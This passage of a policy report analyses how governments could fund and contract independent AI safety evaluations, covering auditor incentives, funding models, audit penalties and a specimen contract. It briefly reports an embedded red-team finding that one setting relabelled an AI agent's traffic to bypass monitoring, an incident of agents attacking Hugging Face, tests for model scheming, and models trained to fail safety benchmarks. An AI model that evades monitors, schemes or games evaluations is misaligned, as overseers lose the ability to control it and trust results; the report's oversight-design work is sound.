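The central pool mostly paid for audits that plants would have bought anyway, but it made those audits more accurate. It paid $900 for an audit that would have cost the plant about $480. If the regulator had collected that $480 from each plant and added $420, it could have paid auditors the same fee at less than half the public cost, not counting the back-checks.

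### Why rewards for finding violations can backfire

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) argue in *Both Eyes Open* that a government would discourage good auditing if it paid auditors for every violation they found. They model a system in which the government requires AI developers to use private regulators, companies licensed to check whether developers work safely. Each regulator decides whether to invest in good tests, and developers see that decision before choosing whether to take safety precautions.

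Suppose good testing costs $1 million per developer, while careless testing costs nothing and finds nothing. The government pays a regulator $3 million for each unsafe developer it catches. If a regulator's tests are good enough to deter the developer from unsafe work, the regulator catches no one and loses the $1 million it spent on testing. A careless regulator breaks even, so regulators have no reason to invest in good tests, and the developer can ignore them.

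A flat fee of $3 million doesn't help either, because a careless regulator keeps all of it. Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators unless the government finds that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have caught. A careful regulator then keeps $2 million after costs, and a careless one gets nothing if the government discovers its mistake.

The government won't always discover it, though. If a fee of $F$ goes to every regulator that isn't caught missing something, good testing costs $c$, and the government discovers a careless regulator's mistake with probability $q$, then careful work pays better when

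$$F - c > (1-q)F, \qquad \text{or} \qquad F > \frac{c}{q}$$

A test that costs $1 million needs a fee of more than $2 million if the government discovers half of such mistakes, and more than $5 million if it discovers only a fifth. Spending money on checking auditors can therefore reduce their fees. Bova and colleagues also find that very generous payments can lead to too much regulation when the risks are low.

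The model assumes populations of 50 regulators and 50 developers, and a government that can force every developer to take part. Neither assumption fits the current AI industry. But its main point about deterrence seems likely to hold, because a developer may have behaved well only because it expected the audit that found nothing.

Back-checks would also need to be more frequent than in Gujarat. An auditor there took so many readings that checking 20% of them revealed a lot about its accuracy. An AI evaluator might complete only three audits a year. If each had a 20% chance of a back-check, there would be a 51% chance that none would be checked, so a government should probably check most of the audits it relies on.

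Repeating an AI evaluation is also harder than measuring a chimney's smoke a second time. The developer has to grant access again and may have changed the model in the meantime. Two competent evaluators can reach different results because they designed their tests differently, as OpenAI and UK AISI did with GPT-6 Astra. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors document their methods well enough for someone else to reproduce them, which would help distinguish careless work from reasonable disagreement.

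### How AI evaluators get their money

Brundage and colleagues write that AI evaluators generally rely on a mixture of philanthropy and payments from developers. In January 2026, they estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on evaluating the safety of the most advanced AI systems. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20. UK AISI had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in public funding.

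METR says it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, except free use of the companies' products. It also has access to unreleased models. In a disclosure quoted by NPR, METR acknowledged that this access "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". If it followed the same policy in the summer of 2026, it received no fee for investigating how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

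Turning down fees removes one source of pressure, but METR still needs developers to give it access for future evaluations, and the free computing it receives is worth money. METR also disclosed that it works from a research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and that some of its own staff have close personal relationships with people at the companies.

Such ties are hard to avoid in a small field. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise have probably crossed paths with the companies during their careers. Many experts also own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues recommend that a lead auditor hold no direct stake in the company being audited, and that everyone else on the team disclose any they have.

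Commercial firms can have larger conflicts of interest. Accenture does embedded work at Anthropic and also sells Anthropic's products. NPR found that the press releases about the embedded work did not address this potential conflict. An evaluator in this position could lose much more than an audit fee if it upset the developer.

Evaluators' contracts with developers are usually confidential, so it is often hard to tell which evaluators charge the developer for a particular test. Some developers don't name all of their evaluators. A government therefore can't easily tell whether its own payment would replace a developer's fee, a donor's grant or nothing.

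### Evaluators who work inside the company

An auditor's access can matter as much as its funding. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, including to internal systems, documents and staff, and describes two early examples.

In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to get past the systems that monitor the company's internal AI agents. METR found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. For instance, changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic so that it bypassed monitoring entirely. Anthropic fixed another flaw within 24 hours of METR identifying it.

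METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, also investigated the Hugging Face attack from inside OpenAI. They planned to spend two days there but spent six. Even so, they could not query the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data. OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from their report, except for an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms.

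Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have a continuous presence and publish detailed reports at least quarterly. Developers could remove sensitive information, but not findings that are merely embarrassing. Evaluators would avoid any payment that depends on the outcome and significant commercial ties with the developers they assess. These limits seem hard to reconcile with Accenture's sales work for Anthropic.

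The paper also suggests rotating evaluators and making them wait before taking a job at a developer they assessed or one of its competitors. But new evaluators have to learn the developer's systems from scratch, and limits on future jobs make it harder to recruit from an already small pool.

The staff costs of such assessments are fairly low. If an evaluator costs $300,000 a year including overheads, three weeks of work costs about $17,000. A permanent team of five at each of five developers would cost $7.5 million a year, which is much less than UK AISI's budget. These figures exclude the developer's own costs, such as supervising the evaluators and protecting its trade secrets.

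The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have already committed to hosting embedded evaluators, so a government that paid either company only to host them would probably be paying for something the company had already promised. The government might get more by paying for a larger team, a second evaluator, or publication rights that the developer hasn't offered.

### Comparing the sources of money

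| Who pays | Who would choose the evaluator | Main threat to independence | Would it add audits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Usually the developer | The evaluator wants to keep the client | No new money, so only if laws or customers demand more |
| Government | A public agency, if the developer has to accept its choice | Political pressure | Few where developers already pay or the law requires an audit |
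| Levy on developers | Whoever runs the pool | Influence from the largest contributors | Mostly at developers that currently buy few |
| Philanthropy | The evaluator and developer, by agreement | The need for access, and donors' own interests | Yes, unless the money replaces another donor's |

Having developers pay the auditor costs the public nothing directly and doesn't displace anyone else's funding. Brundage and colleagues suggest ways to limit the conflict of interest this creates, including standard contracts and a cap on how much an evaluator earns from one client. Other professions often set this cap at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. An evaluator whose only clients were five leading developers paying equal fees would get 20% of its income from each. It would need at least seven such clients to stay below 15%, so it might also have to work for smaller AI companies or in other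 industries.

If the government takes over the auditor's fee, the auditor no longer depends on the developer for money. But if the developer was already paying for the audit, or a law such as Illinois' SB 315 requires large developers to commission one every year, the government gets a more independent audit but not an additional one.

The government could instead collect the developer's usual fee, choose the evaluator itself, and use public money only for a deeper examination. This approach would have saved money in Gujarat. The government would need either a legal power to collect the fee or a developer willing to give up its choice of evaluator.

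Evaluators also have limited staff. Suppose an evaluator can complete ten audits a year, is already fully booked, and the government hires it for three more. Unless it can recruit, it has to drop three audits it had planned for other clients. The government would record three new audits, but the total would still be ten. Long-term funding that lets evaluators train new people may therefore add more audits than a series of one-off contracts.

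A levy on every developer would fund a common pool used to hire evaluators. Brundage and colleagues think even a small levy could support a large expansion of auditing. Developers would also have one less reason to refuse an audit, because they would pay the levy whether or not they were audited.

Suppose three developers each spend $8 million a year on outside evaluators and two spend nothing, for a total of $24 million. A levy then takes $5 million from each of the five. If the first three each cut their direct payments to $3 million, total spending rises to $34 million, and all the extra $10 million comes from the two that had paid nothing. If the first three stop their direct payments, the total rises by only $1 million, but an independent body now controls all the money.

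The Gujarat trial was closer to a common pool than to the other models, although the researchers raised the money instead of collecting it from plants. Random assignment would be harder in AI because evaluators specialise. A biology group can't easily replace one that looks for deception. A pool could assign evaluators at random within each speciality that has enough of them. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year when an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, which would suit AI developers.

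Philanthropy lets an evaluator work without developers' fees, but donors can withdraw, and some may have a conflict of interest, such as shares in a developer. Public money can also replace donations. Suppose donors give an evaluator $10 million a year, the government adds $4 million, and the donors respond by giving $3 million less. The evaluator gains only $1 million. If the donors give that $3 million to another evaluator, the field still gains $4 million. A government could ask the main donors about their plans, or make its grant conditional on their continued support.

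Brundage and colleagues also consider having insurers pay. An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, so it has good reason to want an accurate audit. The developer would probably still pay through its premiums, but it would no longer choose the evaluator. They don't yet recommend any one of these models, but they call for progress by the end of 2026 toward arrangements in which evaluators don't depend on the companies they examine.

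Public money would probably add most where developers and donors pay for little. Brundage and colleagues found that Meta, Mistral and xAI had worked with outside evaluators less consistently than OpenAI and Anthropic had, and they knew of no outside testing of Chinese models before release. Back-checks are another good candidate for public money, because a developer has little reason to pay for a second opinion on a favourable audit. A government that bought one would therefore be unlikely to replace an existing payment. It could start by back-checking the evaluations it already uses to make decisions.

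## Payment forms, contract terms and monitoring

Once a government has decided what safety work to buy, it has to choose what will trigger payment, which work it won't pay for and whose records it will check. The options are easiest to compare for a single purchase, such as a test of whether an unreleased model could help someone make a biological weapon.

### Biology tests that governments already buy

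In August 2025 the US government agreed terms with five organisations, including SecureBio, Deloitte and Battelle, to develop tests of what AI models can do in chemistry and biology. None of the five develops advanced AI models. According to NIST's *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025), the agreements ran for one year, with options for four more, and had a ceiling of $3 million. It is unclear whether the five share that ceiling or each have their own.

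These are basic ordering agreements, which settle the terms in advance and let the government order work as needed. Signature Science (2025), another of the five, says CAISI will issue individual task orders under the ceiling. The ceiling is therefore a poor guide to actual spending. Federal Compass' *AI Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities BOA*, an entry in a commercial database, shows about $332,000 committed to SecureBio, or 11% of the $3 million ceiling.

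The European Union made a similar purchase through a €9.08 million tender, split into six lots, for help with testing AI models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. A forum post, *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, lists €1.8 million for the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A consortium led by the nonprofit FAR.AI won the three-year contract for that lot (*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, 2026), so the budget is probably around €600,000 a year.

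The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, requires contractors to provide new evaluation tools that are private to the Commission, fit existing public tests into its framework, and run uplift studies on request. An uplift study measures how much better people do at a task with a model's help.

SecureBio (2026), a member of the consortium, says it will adapt tests it has already made, such as its Virology Capabilities Test, and develop custom ones to fill gaps. A buyer that prices the two kinds of work separately can pay to adapt an existing test without paying for its design again.

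Both governments are paying evaluators, but evaluators need a developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model. The EU's AI Office has a legal power to evaluate general-purpose models. In the US, CAISI relies on voluntary agreements, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the centre's new name. The US government therefore has more reason to consider paying the developer as well.

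### Six ways to pay for one evaluation

Suppose a developer has already planned $2 million of biology tests for its next model. The government wants another $3 million of work before release: extra access for an outside evaluator, a set of secret tests and an uplift study. If the government pays $5 million for the whole evaluation, $2 million goes to work the developer would have done anyway.

| Form of payment | What triggers payment | How planned work gets paid for | What the government must monitor |
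|---|---|---|---|
| Cost reimbursement | Recorded spending | The developer charges planned staff time and computing to the contract | Timesheets, payroll and computing logs for the whole safety team |
| Fixed price | Acceptance of the finished evaluation | The developer reuses planned tests and keeps what it saves | Whether the tests are new and meet the specification |
| Milestones | Acceptance of each stage | The developer had already planned or finished the early stages | Each stage, fast enough not to hold up testing |
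| Benchmark score | A score that reaches a target | The score would have improved anyway | Whether the questions stay secret and the model is trying its best |
| Prize or bounty | A verified finding | People claim flaws they already knew about | Discovery dates, duplicates and whether each flaw is real |
| Advance purchase commitment | Delivery of work that meets a standard set beforehand | Sellers deliver methods they had already developed | Whether the work meets the standard and who else would have bought it |

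Cost reimbursement suits open-ended work, such as attempts to get around a model's safeguards, because nobody knows how long it will take. But the developer in the example could bill the full $5 million with accurate timesheets, so an auditor would need to look at the whole team. If the contract pays for four scientists and the biology team grows from 12 people to 13, the company was probably already paying for the work of three of the four.

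A government that pays a fixed price doesn't need to know how many hours the work took, but it does need to describe exactly what it wants, such as the answers three versions of the model give to 400 secret questions. Otherwise, the developer can hand over whatever it had already planned to produce.

The Pentagon's prototype agreement with OpenAI is a fixed-amount deal, according to the contract database HigherGov. The Pentagon committed only $1,999,998 of the possible $200 million when it signed. Committing money gradually lets a government stop if the early work turns out to be of little use.

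Milestones do the same within a single contract. In an unrelated equipment purchase, NIST planned to pay a fixed price, with "milestone payments following inspection and acceptance of individual deliverables". The same clause could work for an evaluation, but the government should pay little for the early stages. If it pays $1 million for a test plan the developer had already written, the developer can take the money and withdraw without doing anything new.

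Paying for benchmark scores is particularly risky in biology. A low score on a test of dangerous knowledge makes a model look safe, so a developer might train its model to fail the test's questions while leaving similar knowledge intact. Scores can also improve a lot without public money. OpenAI achieved the 68-point gap in refusal rates between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna without being paid for it. At $50,000 per percentage point, a government would have paid $3.4 million for that gap.

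The best test can also change during a contract. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) write in *SecureBio AI* that SecureBio's work in 2025 moved from testing whether a model knows biology toward testing whether it meaningfully adds to people's ability to cause harm.

Bounties work better for finding flaws in safeguards. To avoid paying for flaws the developer already knows about, the government could have the developer file a sealed list of them before the bounty opens. A bounty pays nothing for a thorough search that finds no flaws, so it has to be large enough to make up for those searches. Anthropic already runs its own bounty, and public money might only replace what the company spends on it.

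In an advance purchase commitment, a buyer promises to buy something at a set price if anyone produces it. Donors have used these commitments to encourage vaccine development. A government might promise $500,000 for each of the first ten uplift studies that meet a published standard. It would owe up to $5 million, or nothing if nobody delivered. This promise is stronger than NIST's ordering agreements, which don't guarantee that an evaluator will receive any orders. It could therefore persuade evaluators to hire more staff. An advance purchase commitment is less useful for buying a test of one unreleased model, because only the developer can provide access.

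For the evaluation in the example, a fixed price, split across clearly new deliverables, is probably best. Cost reimbursement could make sense for any open-ended part.

### Success metrics in prototype agreements

US prototype agreements already contain a clause that could include safety conditions. According to the Defense Acquisition University's guide *Contracting Cone*, every prototype other transaction agreement must define successful completion. One way to meet that definition is to satisfy "success metrics" written into the agreement.

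Completing a prototype successfully can be worth much more to a company than the prototype payment. The Department of Defense's proposed rule *Transactions Other Than Contracts, Grants, or Cooperative Agreements for Prototype Projects* (2024) explains that a company that won its prototype agreement competitively and completed it successfully can receive a follow-on production deal without a new competition.

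Pistillo and Stix (2025), in *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security*, propose using the metrics to make developers pass safety tests. The tests would check whether a model schemes, meaning that it hides its real aims or abilities, and whether the safeguards could contain it if it did. Before signing, the government would set acceptable failure rates and the access, time, resources and number of tests that evaluators need. A developer whose prototype failed would not get the production deal. The proposal draws on Apollo Research's own testing. Pistillo and Stix acknowledge that nobody can yet set a precise threshold for scheming, so they suggest a range that depends on how sensitive the use is.

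A maximum failure rate makes sense when the government is buying a model, because it wants a product that behaves well, but not when it is buying an evaluation, because the developer would then have a reason to find no problems. The metrics for an evaluation should cover how thorough the testing is, and the fee should be the same whether the model passes or fails.

DAU notes that an agency can declare success early and move part of a prototype into production while other work continues. If the biology tests come last, the developer may already have its production deal before they begin. The agreement could prevent this by requiring the tests before any production award.

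The DAU guide also lets an agency count a "particularly favorable or unexpected result" as success, so officials could overlook a failed safety test. An agency that wants a binding safety condition would need to say that this exception doesn't apply to that condition.

According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the Defense Department's 2023 guide suggests telling bidders how the government will judge success. This helps developers prepare realistic bids, but it also gives them time to remove already planned tests from their budgets and offer those tests as new work. Success metrics can show that a developer ran the tests, but not whether it would have run them without the contract.

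### Terms that screen out existing work

A developer's own test plan and budget are the best evidence of what it would have done without government payment, especially if it wrote them before it knew what the government wanted to buy. A government could require developers to file both every January to be eligible for contracts later that year. Each plan would list the tests, staff and computing for every model the developer expected to release. If the government later bought an evaluation, it would not pay for anything already in the plan.

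Developers may not want to share their plans with a government that might never buy anything. They could instead file a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the plan. The government would see the plan only if negotiations began, and could then check it against the code, since any edit to the plan would change the code. Each developer would have to be limited to one code, since otherwise it could file codes for several plans and reveal whichever listed the least work.

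The contract should also exclude work that the law requires or that the developer has publicly promised. For example, the White House accord lists biological and chemical threats among the areas that need safeguards, according to Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026). A signatory should not be able to charge the government for the basic outside assessment it has already promised.

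A clause that excludes work developers have already pledged to do will rule out useful work if it is too broad. A two-day outside review of biological risks might satisfy a pledge, but the government could still want a month of testing. The contract could exclude only the minimum needed to meet the pledge and pay for the rest. The clause also gives developers a reason to promise less in public. It could cover only pledges made before a date earlier than the programme's announcement, so that developers would not lose funding by making later ones. The government would then sometimes pay for work they had already pledged to do.

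A contract that lists the new staff and computing power it will fund makes the work easier to trace, but the developer could still move its best hacking specialists into the biology team and leave their old jobs empty. The contract therefore also needs a maintenance-of-effort condition, which requires the developer to keep up its existing level of safety work across the whole company. The condition needs a fixed definition of safety so that the developer can't meet it by relabelling other research.

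Cost sharing is a limited way to screen out work that would have happened anyway. Suppose the government offers to pay half the cost of a $3 million uplift study. A developer that had already planned the study will accept, because the offer saves it $1.5 million. A developer that values the study at only $1 million will refuse, because its half would cost more than that, although it would have done the study for a larger subsidy. The government ends up funding only the study that would have happened without its money.

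Cost sharing discourages a developer from padding its bills, because the developer pays half the cost of every unnecessary hour. It is therefore most useful in a cost-reimbursement contract that already excludes work the developer had planned to do.

Publication and replication rights can be additional even when the developer would have run the tests anyway. If a developer had planned $2 million of biology tests but meant to keep the results private, a government might pay $200,000 for the right to publish a summary, rather than paying for the tests themselves. It could also buy the right to have another evaluator repeat some of the tests (a back-check).

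Choosing deliverables that are visibly new is often easier than proving what a developer had planned. For example, developers often give outside evaluators only a few days of access, so a contract could pay for access from the sixth day up to the 20 days that AEF-1 advises. Most of that extra time would not have been provided without the contract, unless developers were already about to offer much longer access.

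Tests that the government designs have a similar advantage, because a developer can't have already run a test it has never seen. The developer could still cancel a similar test of its own, which is another reason to ask for the plan.

Designing good tests takes expertise that governments often lack. When NIST advertised for someone to design CAISI's biological evaluations, it used a hiring authority for occupations with a severe shortage of candidates. Evaluators such as SecureBio can write the tests instead, but they also work with developers, so the contract should bar them from showing the government's secret questions to a developer or reusing those questions in a developer's work.

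### Spending audits and penalties

A clawback clause requires the developer to return money it received for excluded work. On its own, this doesn't give the developer a reason to bill honestly. If it charges $2 million of existing work to the contract and nobody notices, it keeps the money. If somebody does notice, it returns the $2 million and is no worse off than if it had billed honestly, apart from any damage to its reputation.

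The contract therefore needs a penalty as well. Suppose a developer that gets caught must repay the $2 million and pay a further $6 million. If the chance of an audit is $p$ and audits always detect the false charge, the developer's expected gain is

$$2(1-p) - 6p$$

in millions of dollars. This is zero or less when $p$ is at least $2/(2+6)$, or 25%.

Audits will miss some cases. If an audit detects a fraction $d$ of false charges, the amount charged is $G$ and the penalty is $P$, then cheating doesn't pay when

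$$p \geq \frac{G}{d(G+P)}$$

If audits catch only half of such cases, the government has to audit at least 50% of contracts. If they catch a fifth, even auditing every contract isn't enough, because the developer still has only a 20% chance of getting caught. The penalty would then have to rise to at least $8 million.

A fixed $6 million penalty works less well against larger false charges. If audits caught every false charge, the government would need to audit 14% of contracts to deter a $1 million false charge, but 50% to deter a $6 million one. With a penalty of three times the false charge, the required share would be 25% whatever the size of the charge.

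Audits are cheap compared with the money at stake. If each costs $200,000 and the government audits half of its contracts, the average cost is $100,000 per contract. But a high penalty makes auditors' mistakes more expensive. If auditors wrongly accuse 5% of the honest developers they audit, an honest developer with a 50% chance of an audit and $8 million at stake has an expected loss of $200,000, so it will probably want a higher price. Courts may also refuse to enforce a penalty that is out of proportion to the harm, so a government might need legislation to support a large one.

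The records auditors need depend on how the government pays. The Department of Defense's guidance on other transactions (2023) distinguishes payments based on expenditure from fixed payments. Auditors need payroll, invoices and computing logs for payments based on expenditure. Access logs, raw test results and the date of each test matter more for a fixed-price evaluation, because auditors can use them to check whether the developer delivered something new.

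None of these records directly shows what would have happened without the contract. Auditors can catch a developer that bills for a test already listed in its January plan, but they will rarely catch one whose managers had agreed to run the test without writing the decision down. The 50% detection rate in the example is therefore reasonable only if the developer keeps good records, and it could be much lower for unwritten plans.

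### Developers that are costly to inspect

*Contract Design With Safety Inspections* (Fallah and Jordan, 2023) studies a buyer that can encourage safe work by paying more or inspecting more often. A company decides whether to take a costly safety precaution, and it loses its whole payment if an inspection or an accident shows that it didn't.

Suppose the payment is $T$, the precaution costs $k$, and skipping it has a chance $\alpha$ of causing a visible accident. If everything else about the company's work stays the same, it will take the precaution when the probability of inspection is at least

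$$1 - \frac{1-k/T}{1-\alpha}$$

Suppose a precaution costs a company $2 million, skipping it has a 5% chance of causing an accident, and the company loses its government payment if an accident happens or an inspection finds that it skipped the precaution. Without inspections, a company receiving $10 million would skip the precaution, because it would save $2 million and lose only $500,000 on average. To prevent this, the government must inspect about 16% of the time. If the payment is $20 million, inspecting about 5% of the time is enough, because the company has more to lose.

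As inspections get more expensive, the best contract in the model includes fewer of them and pays the company more. A buyer with several suppliers and a limited inspection budget may not inspect the suppliers that are most expensive to inspect. Fallah and Jordan point out that companies could exploit this by making themselves harder to inspect.

An AI developer could make its audits more expensive by scattering its records across several systems or insisting that auditors work only at its offices. Suppose an audit of a well-organised developer costs $100,000 and an audit of a disorganised one costs $1 million. For $1 million, the government could audit ten contracts with organised developers or one with a disorganised developer. If it chose the ten, it would reward poor record-keeping, because the disorganised developer would avoid an audit.

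To avoid this, the contract can specify how the developer must keep its records and require it to pay any extra audit costs that poor records cause. The government should also set audit probabilities before it knows how difficult each audit will be.

The model leaves out important problems by assuming that inspections always reveal whether the company took the precaution, and that unsafe work is so harmful that the buyer will never accept it. It also deals with safety rather than with whether the work would have happened anyway.

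### What strict terms cost

Publishing the details of a biological evaluation could help someone build a weapon, so the questions and the model's answers may have to stay secret. This makes it harder for other scientists to check the work. A government can usually still publish how long the evaluator had, which version of the model it tested and whether it found a serious problem.

Better technology might reduce this problem. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* announces joint research with a nonprofit whose software lets organisations run computations together securely. If such methods work well enough, an evaluator might be able to test a developer's model without seeing the model or revealing the test questions.

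Strict terms also take time and money. If lawyers, accountants and record-keeping added $500,000 to a contract, that would be about 17% of a $3 million evaluation, but more than the total government commitment to SecureBio listed in the Federal Compass entry. Full screening therefore makes sense for large payments to developers, while for small orders from evaluators, a short list of the evaluator's existing tests and funding is probably enough.

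Developers may refuse to sign contracts with demanding terms. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI companies of many sizes. They generally saw the Defense Department as an attractive customer despite its contracting practices, and preferred agreements that were quick, flexible and open to negotiation. A contract that requires access to internal plans and audit rights, and imposes large penalties, would have few of those qualities.

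The government could make such a contract more attractive by dropping its least useful terms. Cost sharing would be a sensible one to drop, since it does little to screen out work the contractor already planned to do.

Developers might also cut their safety work before signing. Suppose a developer that expects a contract cuts its planned budget for biology tests from $2 million to $500,000. The government may then pay $1.5 million to restore the cut tests. If negotiations fail or take too long, the model might launch with less testing than if the programme had never existed.

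The government could compare the plan with the developer's tests for its previous two models, which would reveal a sudden drop in testing. But developers also retire tests for good reasons, as OpenAI did with three of its hacking evaluations in 2026. The government could ask the developer to explain each missing test and refuse to pay for any that reappeared under the contract. Paying mainly for outside access and secret tests would also help, because the developer could not increase its payment by cutting its own tests.

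### A specimen contract

The contract below covers the $3 million of additional work in the example. A US agency with the necessary authority could write it as an other transaction agreement. The prices are illustrative. The agency would pay the outside evaluator separately.

| Term | What the contract requires | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Before release, the developer gives an evaluator of the agency's choice 20 business days of access, runs the agency's secret biology tests on three versions of the model, and hosts an uplift study. | The agency can see whether each part happens, and the developer can't have run the secret tests already. |
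| Existing plans | Before discussing the price, the developer hands over its dated biology test plan and budget for this model, and its test records for the previous two. | The plan shows the baseline, and the older records help reveal a sudden cut. |
| Exclusions | The agency doesn't pay for work in the plan, work the law requires, or the minimum needed to meet pledges made before the programme's announcement. | The developer would probably do this work anyway. |
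| Price | The agency pays $40,000 for each day of access after the fifth, $900,000 for the secret tests and $1.5 million for the uplift study. | Developers may already offer about five days unpaid. Separate prices show how much to recover if one item isn't new. |
| Payment | The agency pays for each item within 30 days of accepting it, whether or not the model does well. | The developer gets nothing for unfinished work and has less reason to avoid bad results. |
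| Staff and computing | The developer names the added staff, tracks the added computing separately, and keeps its other safety work within 10% of the planned level. | Otherwise, it could move people and computing from other safety work. |
| Repeat tests | The developer keeps the tested versions available for 90 days so that another evaluator can repeat a fifth of the tests. | New work can still be careless, and the model may change after release. |
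| Publication | The evaluator publishes its access, methods and main findings within 30 days of release. The agency removes dangerous details, and the developer can remove trade secrets but not embarrassing findings. | The public learns about problems without getting instructions for a weapon. |
| Audit | The developer keeps records in an agreed format for three years. The agency audits 60% of these contracts at random, and the developer pays any extra costs that poor records cause. | If audits catch half of false charges, 50% is the minimum, so 60% leaves a margin. Developers also gain nothing by being hard to inspect. |
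| Repayment | The developer repays any charge for excluded work, plus a penalty of three times that amount. It pays no penalty if it reports the mistake before the agency selects the contract for audit. | Repayment alone wouldn't deter false charges, and honest mistakes are cheap to correct. |
| Early release | If the developer releases the model before the testing ends, the agency pays only for the items it has already accepted. | The agency wants results while the developer can still fix the model or delay its release. |
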